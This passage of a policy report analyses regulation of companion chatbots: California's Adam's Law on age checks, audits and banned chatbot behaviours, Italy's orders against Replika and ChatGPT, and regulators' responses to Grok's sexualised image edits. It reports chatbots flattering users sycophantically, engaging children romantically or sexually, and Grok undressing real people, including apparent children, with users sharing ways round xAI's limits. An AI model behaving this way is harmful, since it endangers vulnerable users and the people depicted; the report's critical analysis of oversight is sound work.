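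OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed their own ballot measure in California. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required independent audits and sent the auditors' reports to the state. OpenAI, by then facing the Raines' lawsuit, was prepared to accept in January 2026 what the industry had defeated four months earlier. A coalition of child safety and civil society groups objected to a company writing its own regulations, and Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of loopholes and limits on enforcement. The two sponsors halted the measure, and legislators used its framework for SB 1119, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4.

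### Checking ages or protecting everyone

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, but a company can no longer avoid its duties by not knowing which users are children. Under the enacted text (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026), an operator must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. The second option would limit adults to two hours of conversation a day unless the operator knew they were adults, so most companies will probably prefer to check ages.

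*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how the age checks will work. Another California law requires the operating system on a phone or computer to ask for the user's age during setup and pass an age bracket to the apps. Once a chatbot app receives the bracket, the law treats the operator as knowing the user's age range. This method reveals little about the user because the app learns only the bracket. But the bracket is only as accurate as the age entered during setup, and a child who borrows a parent's tablet will look like an adult.

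People who use a chatbot in a web browser may have no such signal, so the operator must reasonably determine that they are not minors. This standard comes from a 2024 social media law that a court blocked in mid-2025. The California attorney general has since proposed rules under that law that would allow age estimates from face scans, government identification, and cryptographic methods that confirm a person's age without revealing anything else, but would not accept a birth date that the user simply types in.

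Age checks mainly reduce the privacy of adults, who may have to show their face or an identity document before they can discuss a medical problem or a divorce. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, asked legislators to apply the bill to all users. That would have removed much of the need to check ages, but it would also have subjected adults to rules written for children. The cryptographic methods are the best compromise if they become widely available, because they keep the company from ever receiving the document.

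A company that excludes minors is exempt from most of the other duties, but it still has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Character.AI, which banned minors from open-ended chat, and Anthropic, which requires Claude's users to be adults, would therefore have to explain how they keep children out.

### From internal work to written evidence

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot to users who include children, the operator must assess the risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. The assessment must summarise the test results and explain the methods. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. The operator must also take and document reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

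OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy. Under Adam's Law, it would have had to document how it had evaluated the risk of severe psychological harm to children, and an omission would have been hard to explain later. But the law does not say how good the results must be, and the company decides whether an update is a substantial modification in the first place. It is also unclear whether the doubts of staff who tried the model would count as an evaluation that the summary must include.

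The July 2026 draft was more demanding here. It required a new assessment every year, covering different age groups and data from actual use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Such data matters because OpenAI's safeguards weakened in long conversations, which are the hardest to reproduce in a test.

The operator has to publish a child safety policy that describes its protections in general terms, including how it identifies children and responds to a crisis. It does not have to publish the risk assessment or show it to a regulator. Business groups argued that staff would be less candid in documents that outsiders could read and use in lawsuits. This is a fair argument against full publication, but a much weaker one against showing the assessment to a regulator.

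### Rules for what a chatbot may say to a child

Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, claiming to be human or conscious, discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, telling a child to hide their use of the chatbot, and expressing romantic interest in a child. Meta's leaked standards had a rule allowing romantic conversations with children, which would break this law for anyone under 18. A single bad answer does not prove a violation, since the law requires only reasonable measures, but a written policy permitting such answers very likely would.

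The list also covers "excessive praise or flattery". An earlier draft had banned "excessively sycophantic" answers, defined partly by whether they served to keep users engaged. Business groups called the term pejorative and subjective. The new wording is easier to apply because nobody has to prove the purpose of the flattery, but it is also narrower, since a chatbot can agree with a teenager's delusion without praising the teenager.

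Several settings must be on by default for children, and only a parent can change them. Under these settings, the chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation to the next, sends no push notifications, and stops after one hour of continuous use or two hours in a day. The rules on memory are looser for users aged 16 and 17. The defaults stay on if no parent has linked an account. This is safer than OpenAI's original parental controls, which did nothing for a teenager in that situation.

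The crisis rules are weaker than they look. They apply only when the operator determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. If the operator's detector misses the conversation, this part of the law does not require it to act. Once it identifies a threat, the operator must do at least one of two things: notify a linked parent as soon as practicable, unless that would put the child at serious risk, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The July draft would have set a 12-hour deadline for notifying a linked parent, which testers could have checked.

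When an operator has notified a parent of such a threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves based on the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. This could help families a great deal, because a lawsuit over a chatbot depends on the conversation, and a company should not be able to lose it through routine deletion. But the rule does not cover an operator that only connects the child to a crisis line, unless it learns of a death or serious self-harm.

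Anyone will be able to report an incident directly to the operator, and by January 2028 the attorney general must open a separate channel for complaints. The enacted version does not include a provision in the July draft that would have let people read other reports made to the company. A parent could have discovered, for example, that 50 families had the same problem.

Adam's Law may leave a six-month gap in California's special duties towards known minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes those in SB 243, such as the three-hour reminder, but their replacements do not start until 1 July. The text does not appear to postpone the deletion until then.

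### Who can sue

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore bring a penalty of up to $50 million. Of these prosecutors, only the attorney general can ask a court to order a company to change its chatbot.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue over the crisis protocol, default settings, required notices and forbidden behaviour, but not over a skipped risk assessment or audit. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and the $1,000 minimum award from SB 243 does not apply. Legislators also dropped the punitive damages that the July draft would have allowed.

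These suits will still be easier in one respect than those the Garcia and Raine families brought. Megan Garcia's lawyers first had to persuade a judge that a chatbot could be a product and that its maker owed users a duty of care. A Californian family will be able to cite a duty in the statute, though it will still have to prove that the violation caused the harm.

A company may also argue that the list of forbidden behaviour violates the First Amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made that argument in 2025 against the crisis protocol in SB 243, saying it regulates speech based on its content. Adam's Law restricts content much more directly. Legislative staff believed that the First Amendment does not protect the output of an AI operating on its own, but no authoritative court ruling supports that view yet.

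### Who shaped Adam's Law

OpenAI lobbied on the bill and then supported it. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, worked with the three legislators who wrote the bill, and that a person familiar with the talks described moments of "intense negotiation". OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. Forlini also reported that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. The enacted text does not exempt it entirely, since the duty to check ages remains.

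Google's approach has attracted the most criticism. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, an NPR investigation (McQue, 2026), found that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that all but one of a group of similar state bills excluded chatbots housed within another service. This could exempt Google and Meta, while a company whose only product is a chatbot would have to comply. The exemption makes little sense as a safety measure, because a chatbot is no safer for a teenager in distress when it is part of a search engine or social network. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue.

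The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that audits under European law were expensive and led to a continuous loop of auditing. TechNet doubted that audits made products safer than a good internal system would. It also pointed out that SB 243 had barely taken effect, so nobody knew yet whether it worked. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the costs would burden small companies most.

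Legislators accommodated many of these objections. They changed the audits from yearly to every two years, as Oakland Privacy had also recommended, and exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million until 2032. The exemption addresses the startups' complaint, but a small app built entirely around artificial girlfriends may be riskier for a teenager than a large company's general assistant.

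Between July and September, the bill became more lenient about who may check compliance, but advocates gained stricter limits on what a chatbot may say to children. The September version added bans on expressing romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance and claiming a special relationship with the child. CFT, a teachers' union, had also wanted to forbid companies to programme chatbots that simulate friendship with children, but the bill did not include that ban.

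### Other states and the push for a federal ban

Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* found that all 12 laws it compared require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. The laws differ more in which chatbots they cover. Most, like California's, cover chatbots that can sustain a relationship, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Nearly all the states exempt business uses. California's narrower definition may cause more disputes, because a company can argue that its assistant does not meet anyone's social needs. But a broad definition can require crisis protocols for software that users are unlikely to confide in.

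Colorado also requires companies to estimate users' ages, and the methods in its draft rules largely match those California has proposed. Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets individuals sue. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that the law could cover an ordinary company that gives its chatbot a friendly personality to build brand loyalty.

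In 2026, New York's legislature instead passed a bill that bans 12 features in chatbots for minors. The bill builds on the language of AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and two California child advocacy groups wanted SB 1119 to adopt parts of the New York bill. Compliance with a ban is easier to check than compliance with a duty to assess risk, since a tester can often find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot has the banned feature. But companies can invent harmful features that aren't on the list, which a risk assessment might catch.

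In 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump White House sought a moratorium on state AI laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, wrote approvingly of the idea. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed state AI laws. A year later, O'Leary predicted that Adam's Law would "set the standard" for young people's safety. The two positions can be compatible, because a company that dislikes having 50 different rules can also solve that problem by helping to write the one that other states copy. The details of California's audit therefore matter more than those of a single state's law normally would.

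### What the audit covers and who will see it

The audit changed repeatedly on its way into law.

| | SB 243, July 2025 draft | SB 1119, July 2026 draft | Adam's Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Regularly | Every year | Every two years, and before some riskier updates |
| Who receives the full report | Not specified | The attorney general | The attorney general, on request and for cause |
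| What the public sees | A summary from the company | An annual report by the attorney general | A summary from the company |
| Access for researchers | None | Anonymised, aggregated data | None |

The auditor examines whether the company has policies and practices that comply with the law and whether it has followed them. The audit report must describe the measures against each risk, the tests of whether they work, any material departures from the law, and whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The last requirement resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but under Adam's Law no regulator approves the company's rules and no compliance director has to report being overruled.

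The company receives the audit report first. It has 30 business days to send the attorney general a summary, along with an officer's statement, not made under penalty of perjury, that the summary is accurate. It has 90 days to post a high-level summary online. The attorney general automatically receives only the company's account of the audit findings, although Sen. Steve Padilla's office announced in *A Victory for Children* that the findings would go to the attorney general. The attorney general can request the full report for cause, and the company can redact trade secrets and private information. The report then stays confidential, although the attorney general can use it to enforce the law.

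The summary may contain just enough to justify such a request. An attorney general who reads that a company departed from the rules on crisis referrals has an obvious reason to ask for more. If the summary is bland, the reason has to come from another source, perhaps parents' complaints or outside tests like those of the Youth AI Safety Institute.

### How independent the auditors will be

A companion statute, AB 1405, which Newsom signed at about the same time, sets rules for the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will keep a public register of AI auditors and collect complaints about them. Auditors may not check their own work or have a financial interest in the company they audit. People who worked for the company on the matter under audit must wait 12 months before they can audit it. Auditors can take a job at the company as soon as the audit ends, though an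 earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months.

The company chooses and pays its auditor, so the audit is not external oversight by the definition Raji and colleagues proposed in 2022. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and those audits catch some misconduct, partly because accountants can lose their licences. California's accountants persuaded legislators to let them follow their existing professional rules instead of those in AB 1405. Other AI auditors risk removal from the register, which is a weaker deterrent in a profession that hardly exists yet.

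Another problem is that companies with chatbots already on the market must complete their first audit on or before 1 January 2029, but auditors do not have to register until that date. Unless the state opens the register early, a company could have its first audit done in 2028 by an unregistered auditor who is not yet bound by AB 1405's independence rules. Adam's Law contains an alternative version of the audit section, with its own independence rules and a signature under penalty of perjury, but that version would have applied only if AB 1405 had failed.

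### Lessons from audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires employers that use certain software to screen job candidates to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and to post a summary. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audits.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. Some may not use such software, and the law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was exempt or ignored the law. The requirement to publish therefore gave the public little information it could act on.

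Adam's Law should do better on this point. Few companies have both a companion chatbot and more than $500 million in revenue, so journalists can easily list them and check each website for a summary. But the same uncertainty could return with the extra audits. A company must commission one before an update if it concludes in its own risk assessment that the update will increase the danger to children. Otherwise no extra audit takes place, and the public cannot see the assessment.

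### What an auditor would need to see

Adam's Law gives auditors access to the documentation reasonably necessary for their work. The company can make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. Some of these limits are sensible, since the files may describe children's most private conversations. But documents mainly show what a company intended and measured. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that OpenAI's alerts to parents did not arrive from new accounts, even though OpenAI had a written system for sending them. An auditor who read only the description of that system could have approved it.

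To find such a failure, an auditor needs to test the chatbot with accounts that behave like children's, as the institute did. The repair depends on whether the detector missed the message, a reviewer dismissed it or the notification got lost. To learn which of these happened, the auditor could go further than the institute and ask the company for its internal logs.

Measuring how often a detector misses children at risk is even harder, because the missed cases are in conversations it did not flag. The hypothetical detector used earlier to explain OpenAI's figures misses 60,000 people at risk among roughly 791 million unflagged users. An auditor picking unflagged users at random would have to review about 13,000 to find one missed case. The numbers for children alone would be smaller, but the proportion could be similar.

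The auditor can save most of this effort by concentrating on conversations that the detector scored just below the threshold for a flag. That requires access to the scores and to a sample of real conversations, with names removed. Adam's Law does not forbid this access, but it does not clearly entitle the auditor to anything beyond documentation, so access will depend largely on the auditor's contract with each company.

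AB 1405 generally requires an auditor's report to disclose anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. A reader of the full report could therefore tell whether the auditor tested the alerts or only read about them. The summaries sent to the attorney general and the public do not have to include that information.

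## Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, forced Replika and ChatGPT out of the country almost three years before California's first law on companion chatbots took effect. It used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which does not mention chatbots but applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The law clearly covers conversations with chatbots, because people tell them about their health, their families and their sex lives. The Garante can order a company to stop processing such data, and a chatbot cannot reply to people without processing what they type.

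### The order against Replika

Replika, an app made by the San Francisco company Luka, creates a virtual companion that the user can set up as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. In early 2023 the press reported tests in which it gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The Garante's president then signed an urgent order, the *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), without waiting for the board to meet.

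The order against Replika had two main grounds. The first was that Replika's privacy policy did not make clear which legal basis Luka relied on to use personal data. The GDPR requires a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use. A contract could not be the basis for children's data, because children in Italy cannot legally make a contract of this kind. The second ground was that Replika did not check users' ages. It asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block users who said they were children.

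The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and disobeying it was a crime. Luka promptly blocked access from Italy. In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order on six conditions. Luka had to show Italian users a better privacy policy, give them an easy way to exercise their data rights, and put an age gate on every registration page. It also had to add a cooling-off period, so that a child who had been refused could not immediately try an earlier birth date. Finally, it needed plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate answers. Luka wrote in July that it had met all six conditions.

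### The faults that remained in 2025

In its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante judged Luka on the state of the app on the day of the first order. Luka had claimed its mobile app already had an age gate by then, but the Garante found none. It fined Luka €5 million, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Luka appealed.

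The Garante also tested the age checks Luka was using in April 2025, more than two years after the order, and found three faults.

- A child who had registered with a false birth date could later enter the real one in the profile and keep using the app.
- The 24-hour cooling-off period did not work in a browser's private mode. A child who had been refused could register with a different email address, even an invented one.
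- The app reacted to signs of a user's age in conversation only if the user stated unambiguously that they were under 18. It then simply asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

The first fault is the hardest to excuse, because Luka would have had a birth date on file showing that the user was a child. In its July 2023 letter, Luka had described the third measure as language analysis that sent users who said they were minors back through the age gate. A regulator that relied on the letter would have thought the problem was solved. The Garante tested the repair, which nobody did after Air Canada's chatbot gave its wrong answer, but it published the results 21 months after Luka's letter. It gave Luka 30 days to fix the faults.

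The legal-basis violation was much easier to fix. In February 2024 Luka rewrote its privacy policy to name a legal basis for each use of data, and the Garante asked for nothing more on that point. The Garante left whether those bases were valid, including for training the model, to a separate investigation.

### The users who lost their companions

In early February 2023, Replika's chatbots also stopped engaging in erotic role-play worldwide. The app had 2 million users, 250,000 of them paying, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). One user, Travis Butterworth, had "married" his chatbot, Lily Rose, within the app. He called her "a shell of her former self" after the change. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

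De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied the users' reactions. In their first survey, 101 people recruited from Replika forums reported feeling closer to their chatbot than to their best human friend. In a second survey, users expected to mourn losing the chatbot more than losing any other technology. The researchers also compared forum posts from before and after the update and found signs of mourning and worse mental health afterwards.

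A larger study by De Freitas and others, summarised in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), examined the Replika update and the launch of the less validating GPT-5, using 54,861 posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants. After both updates, users expressed more negative feelings, wrote more often in terms of loss and more often wanted the old version back. The distress therefore extends beyond changes to sexual features, and a company may also cause it by making a chatbot less flattering for good safety reasons.

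Loneliness alone cannot easily explain a sudden change in the posts, since lonely users were presumably just as lonely the week before. But people who join a Replika forum are probably more attached than most users, upset people post more, and posts can't establish a clinical diagnosis. The studies show that the update hurt some people, but not what share of the 2 million.

*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, found frequent complaints from other users about uninvited sexual behaviour. Twenty-three users, 2.9% of the sample, complained about the role-play feature, and one wrote that it continued after they mentioned being a minor. Luka had no working way to identify children, so it could not reliably turn the feature off for them alone.

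On 24 March 2023, about seven weeks after changing the chatbot, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February switch back to the old version, Tong reported. De Freitas and colleagues expected such an offer to reduce grief, because users would no longer feel that their original companion was gone.

### Whether the order caused the change

De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as Luka's response to the Italian order. But Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, told Tong that the removal had nothing to do with the order and that she wanted to set safety standards proactively. According to The Decoder, she also said the company could not see how to make unfiltered conversation safe for everyone. The blogger giovanh (2023) wrote in *Replika your money or your wife* that Replika had begun filtering conversations in January, before the order.

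Luka's letter to the Garante of 31 March 2023, however, lists the new limit on sexual conversations among the steps Luka had taken with reference to the order. Neither statement is conclusive, because Luka had reason to tell its customers that it was acting on principle and to tell the regulator that it was responding to the order. Most likely, Luka had already started to restrict sexual content and the order made it move faster or go further.

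The order required Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, and Luka did that by blocking the country. The order did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play. Luka itself decided to change the chatbot for adults everywhere else, and did so abruptly and with little explanation. The Garante could have reduced the risk to existing users by asking how Luka would treat them if it changed the product, but in February 2023 it had no obvious reason to expect mass grief over a software update.

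### ChatGPT's month away from Italy

On 30 March 2023, eight weeks after acting against Replika, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. A bug in ChatGPT had caused a data breach on 20 March. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy after the order. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met its conditions, most of them by 30 April. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT*, the conditions covered what OpenAI told people, its legal basis for using their data, and the rights of users and non-users. Non-users were included because a model's training data can contain personal information about people who have never used the app. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in Italy's main media.

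ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April. According to the IAPP, OpenAI had made its privacy policy more visible and given EU citizens a form to refuse the use of their data for training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also lists an age verification system and argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily, which is plausible given the timing. The age check was limited, since OpenAI only began predicting users' ages in January 2026.

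### How the €15 million fine disappeared

The Garante continued investigating and on 20 December 2024 announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, as reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). It also found that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach, had explained its use of data poorly, had no age verification and had not carried out the information campaign. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

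The Tribunale di Roma suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Judge Damiana Colla ruled that the Garante had no power to decide the case. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Her ruling depended on the GDPR's "one-stop shop". If a company has its only or main EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority normally leads cross-border cases. If it has none, each national authority can act on its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February.

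The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it sent Ireland only the continuing ones. Colla held that the Garante should have sent everything, because it had not yet made a final decision. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings the national authorities together. The opinion states that its questions "mainly" concern continuing violations, and she took that word to mean that completed ones could be covered too. She added that, under the Garante's distinction, a court would have to examine the violations before it knew whether the authority had power over them.

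*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique in *European Law Blog*, finds Colla's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the period when a product launches. Her rule has a practical advantage, since a fixed moment for deciding which authority is in charge is easier to apply than a debate over when each violation ended. But it also lets a company launch, see which country investigates, and then open an office in another before the decision arrives. Ireland could still pursue OpenAI over the launch despite the ruling. As of March 2026, however, no other European authority had issued a final decision on that period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, and the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal.

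Luka had tried a similar defence, telling the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. But it did not name the Dutch company or supply any document proving that the company existed, so the Garante kept the case. The Rome ruling will probably not help Luka's appeal unless Luka can produce that proof.

### What data-protection law can and cannot reach

The urgent orders took effect faster than the fines. ChatGPT was offline in Italy less than two weeks after the bug, and OpenAI changed the product within about a month. The fines came roughly two years after the conduct they punished, and a court annulled the larger one. Urgent orders remain available after Colla's ruling, because the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection.

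Ireland's authority also got results without a fine. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court to stop X from using EU users' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Companies seem to respond more readily to losing a market or a source of data than to a fine. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI's owner only €158,000 for failings that included weak safeguards for minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Investors had valued the company at about $1 billion three years earlier.

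A regulator's order can affect people far outside its jurisdiction. The Garante had authority only in Italy, but OpenAI offered its opt-out form across the EU. If the order against Replika contributed to the app's update, it affected users worldwide, although Luka told the Garante that Italians were a minimal share of them.

The law fits chatbots less well when the harm comes from what they say. Replika had given sexual replies to children, and the Garante had to treat this as a failure to design proper safeguards and as collecting more data than a service for adults needed. The legal argument works, but it leads to remedies that keep children out and do little for the remaining users. In the first order, the Garante also expressed concern for emotionally vulnerable people of any age. Of the six conditions, only the tool for reporting inappropriate answers addressed what the chatbot might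 say to a vulnerable adult. In 2025 the Garante found that Luka had added the tool but could not determine what happened to the reports.

The GDPR comes closest to governing a chatbot's answers when they contain false information about a real person. People in Poland and Austria have filed complaints against ChatGPT under its accuracy rule, but there has been no final decision yet. The rule does not protect someone whose chatbot endorses a delusion or discourages them from seeking help. A company with a good privacy policy that keeps children off its service could still release an update as flattering as GPT-4o's.

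## Grok's sexualised images before many regulators at once

Italy acted alone when it ordered Replika and ChatGPT to stop processing Italians' data. In January 2026, authorities in Asia, Europe and the United States acted within weeks against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had been getting Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. xAI restricted the feature in mid-January. Eleven months later, neither the British nor the European investigation had led to a fine over the images.

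### An image editor under every photograph

Grok is available through its own app and website, and as an account on X, Musk's social network. JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* reports that X users could have the AI realistically alter any photo by typing a request under it. People asked it to put women in bikinis, among other things, and the Grok account posted the results publicly. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites Virginia's claim that xAI rolled out image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. xAI had already launched a separate image generator, Grok Imagine, in August, with a "spicy mode" for explicit content.

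Because the images were public, outsiders could collect and count them, which they cannot do with private ChatGPT conversations. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok from 25 December onwards. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,000 images from the week after Christmas. More than half of them showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children.

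Other estimates covered the whole of X. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks. Both figures average 200,000 or more a day, so they agree reasonably well, although they may share some data.

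The number of images involving children is much less certain. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts it at 23,000 or more, less than 1% of the 3 million. It calls all of these child sexual abuse material, but someone counting images can only judge age by appearance, and the legal definition differs between countries. The term "sexualised" is also broad, covering a picture of an adult in a bikini as well as one that would be a crime to share.

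### What xAI's own rules covered

xAI had written safety policies, but they mostly concerned much rarer dangers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), last updated in August, deals with two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Its "basic refusal policy" trains and instructs Grok to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm to others. Stronger safeguards apply to mass violence, weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks. For these subjects, xAI also runs classifiers on what users ask and what the model answers.

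The framework's numerical thresholds reflect the same priorities. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure. A sexualised image of one person would not trigger the stronger safeguards, so xAI relied on its basic refusal policy to stop it.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December, when the images were already spreading. It kept the two thresholds and added a definition of catastrophic risk from a new California law on the most advanced models, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. xAI also repeated its claim that Grok's presence on X helped with safety, because the company could watch the public's use of it and respond rapidly. Strictly speaking, that claim covered only the kinds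 of risk in the framework. But if xAI was watching Grok on X, it could hardly have missed 200,000 sexualised images a day.

xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, which contained the instructions most relevant to the problem. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* found that the prompt's highest-priority rules banned help with requests that "clearly intend" to create or distribute child sexual abuse material. The same rules required Grok to "assume good intent" and not to take "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning underage. Requiring Grok to assume good intent undermines the ban, because it will then rarely find that a request clearly shows bad intent.

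xAI had last updated these rules about two months before Ars Technica read them. Meta's rule on romantic conversations with children did not survive its exposure in the press, but Grok's instructions had been open to anyone and drew wide criticism only after the images appeared. Publication helps only if somebody reads the rules in time and the company listens.

Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material in their jobs. In the same report, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn said that a company that does not draw a hard line at unpleasant content has to deal with more grey areas. Many of Grok's competitors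 avoided these grey areas by refusing to make sexualised images at all, according to Virginia's lawsuit.

### Three steps in two weeks

X first responded publicly by warning its users, without changing the feature. At the start of January, X announced through its Safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

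xAI then limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Many people reported that free accounts still worked, and subscribers could still undress people in real photos, according to TechCrunch's *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*. A paywall reduces the number of images and leaves payment details that may help to identify an offender. But it also meant that xAI was now earning money from the people who continued, and Virginia later argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

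The third step came on 14 January, when xAI announced limits on image editing for all users (Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*). The limits were meant to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. xAI also blocked Grok in places where generating images of people in bikinis is illegal, according to CalMatters (2026).

Virginia alleges that xAI's statements about these limits were false or misleading because users could still make such images in the standalone app and on the website. The state also says that users openly shared ways around the limits and that the company was slow to respond. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

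### What each authority did

| Authority | Date of action | Legal basis | Power used | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | By 12 January 2026 | National rules on online services | Blocking access to Grok | Temporary loss of access |
| Ofcom (UK) | 12 January | Online Safety Act 2023 | Formal investigation with binding demands for information | Open at the last update in October; no provisional findings |
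| California's attorney general | 14 and 16 January | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices | Investigation, then a cease-and-desist letter | Apparently no lawsuit |
| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Formal investigation | Open; no decision |

The blocks were the only measures in the table that directly stopped people from using Grok. They also stopped everyone in both countries from using it for purposes other than making sexualised images.

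Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected people from it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

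Ofcom has no power over much of what Grok does. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could therefore investigate how the images spread on X, but not how the standalone Grok service had created illegal ones. It could at most examine whether that service needed age checks for pornography. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, began investigating whether X and xAI had used people's data lawfully in developing Grok and whether they had built in safeguards. Its investigation can therefore cover the creation of images by the standalone service, which Ofcom's cannot.

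By October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts that had not proved their age could see some age-restricted pornography on X. This fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. After nine months, Ofcom was still gathering evidence on the intimate images and child sexual abuse material that had prompted the investigation. It had not reached a provisional finding, which X would have the right to answer before any fine.

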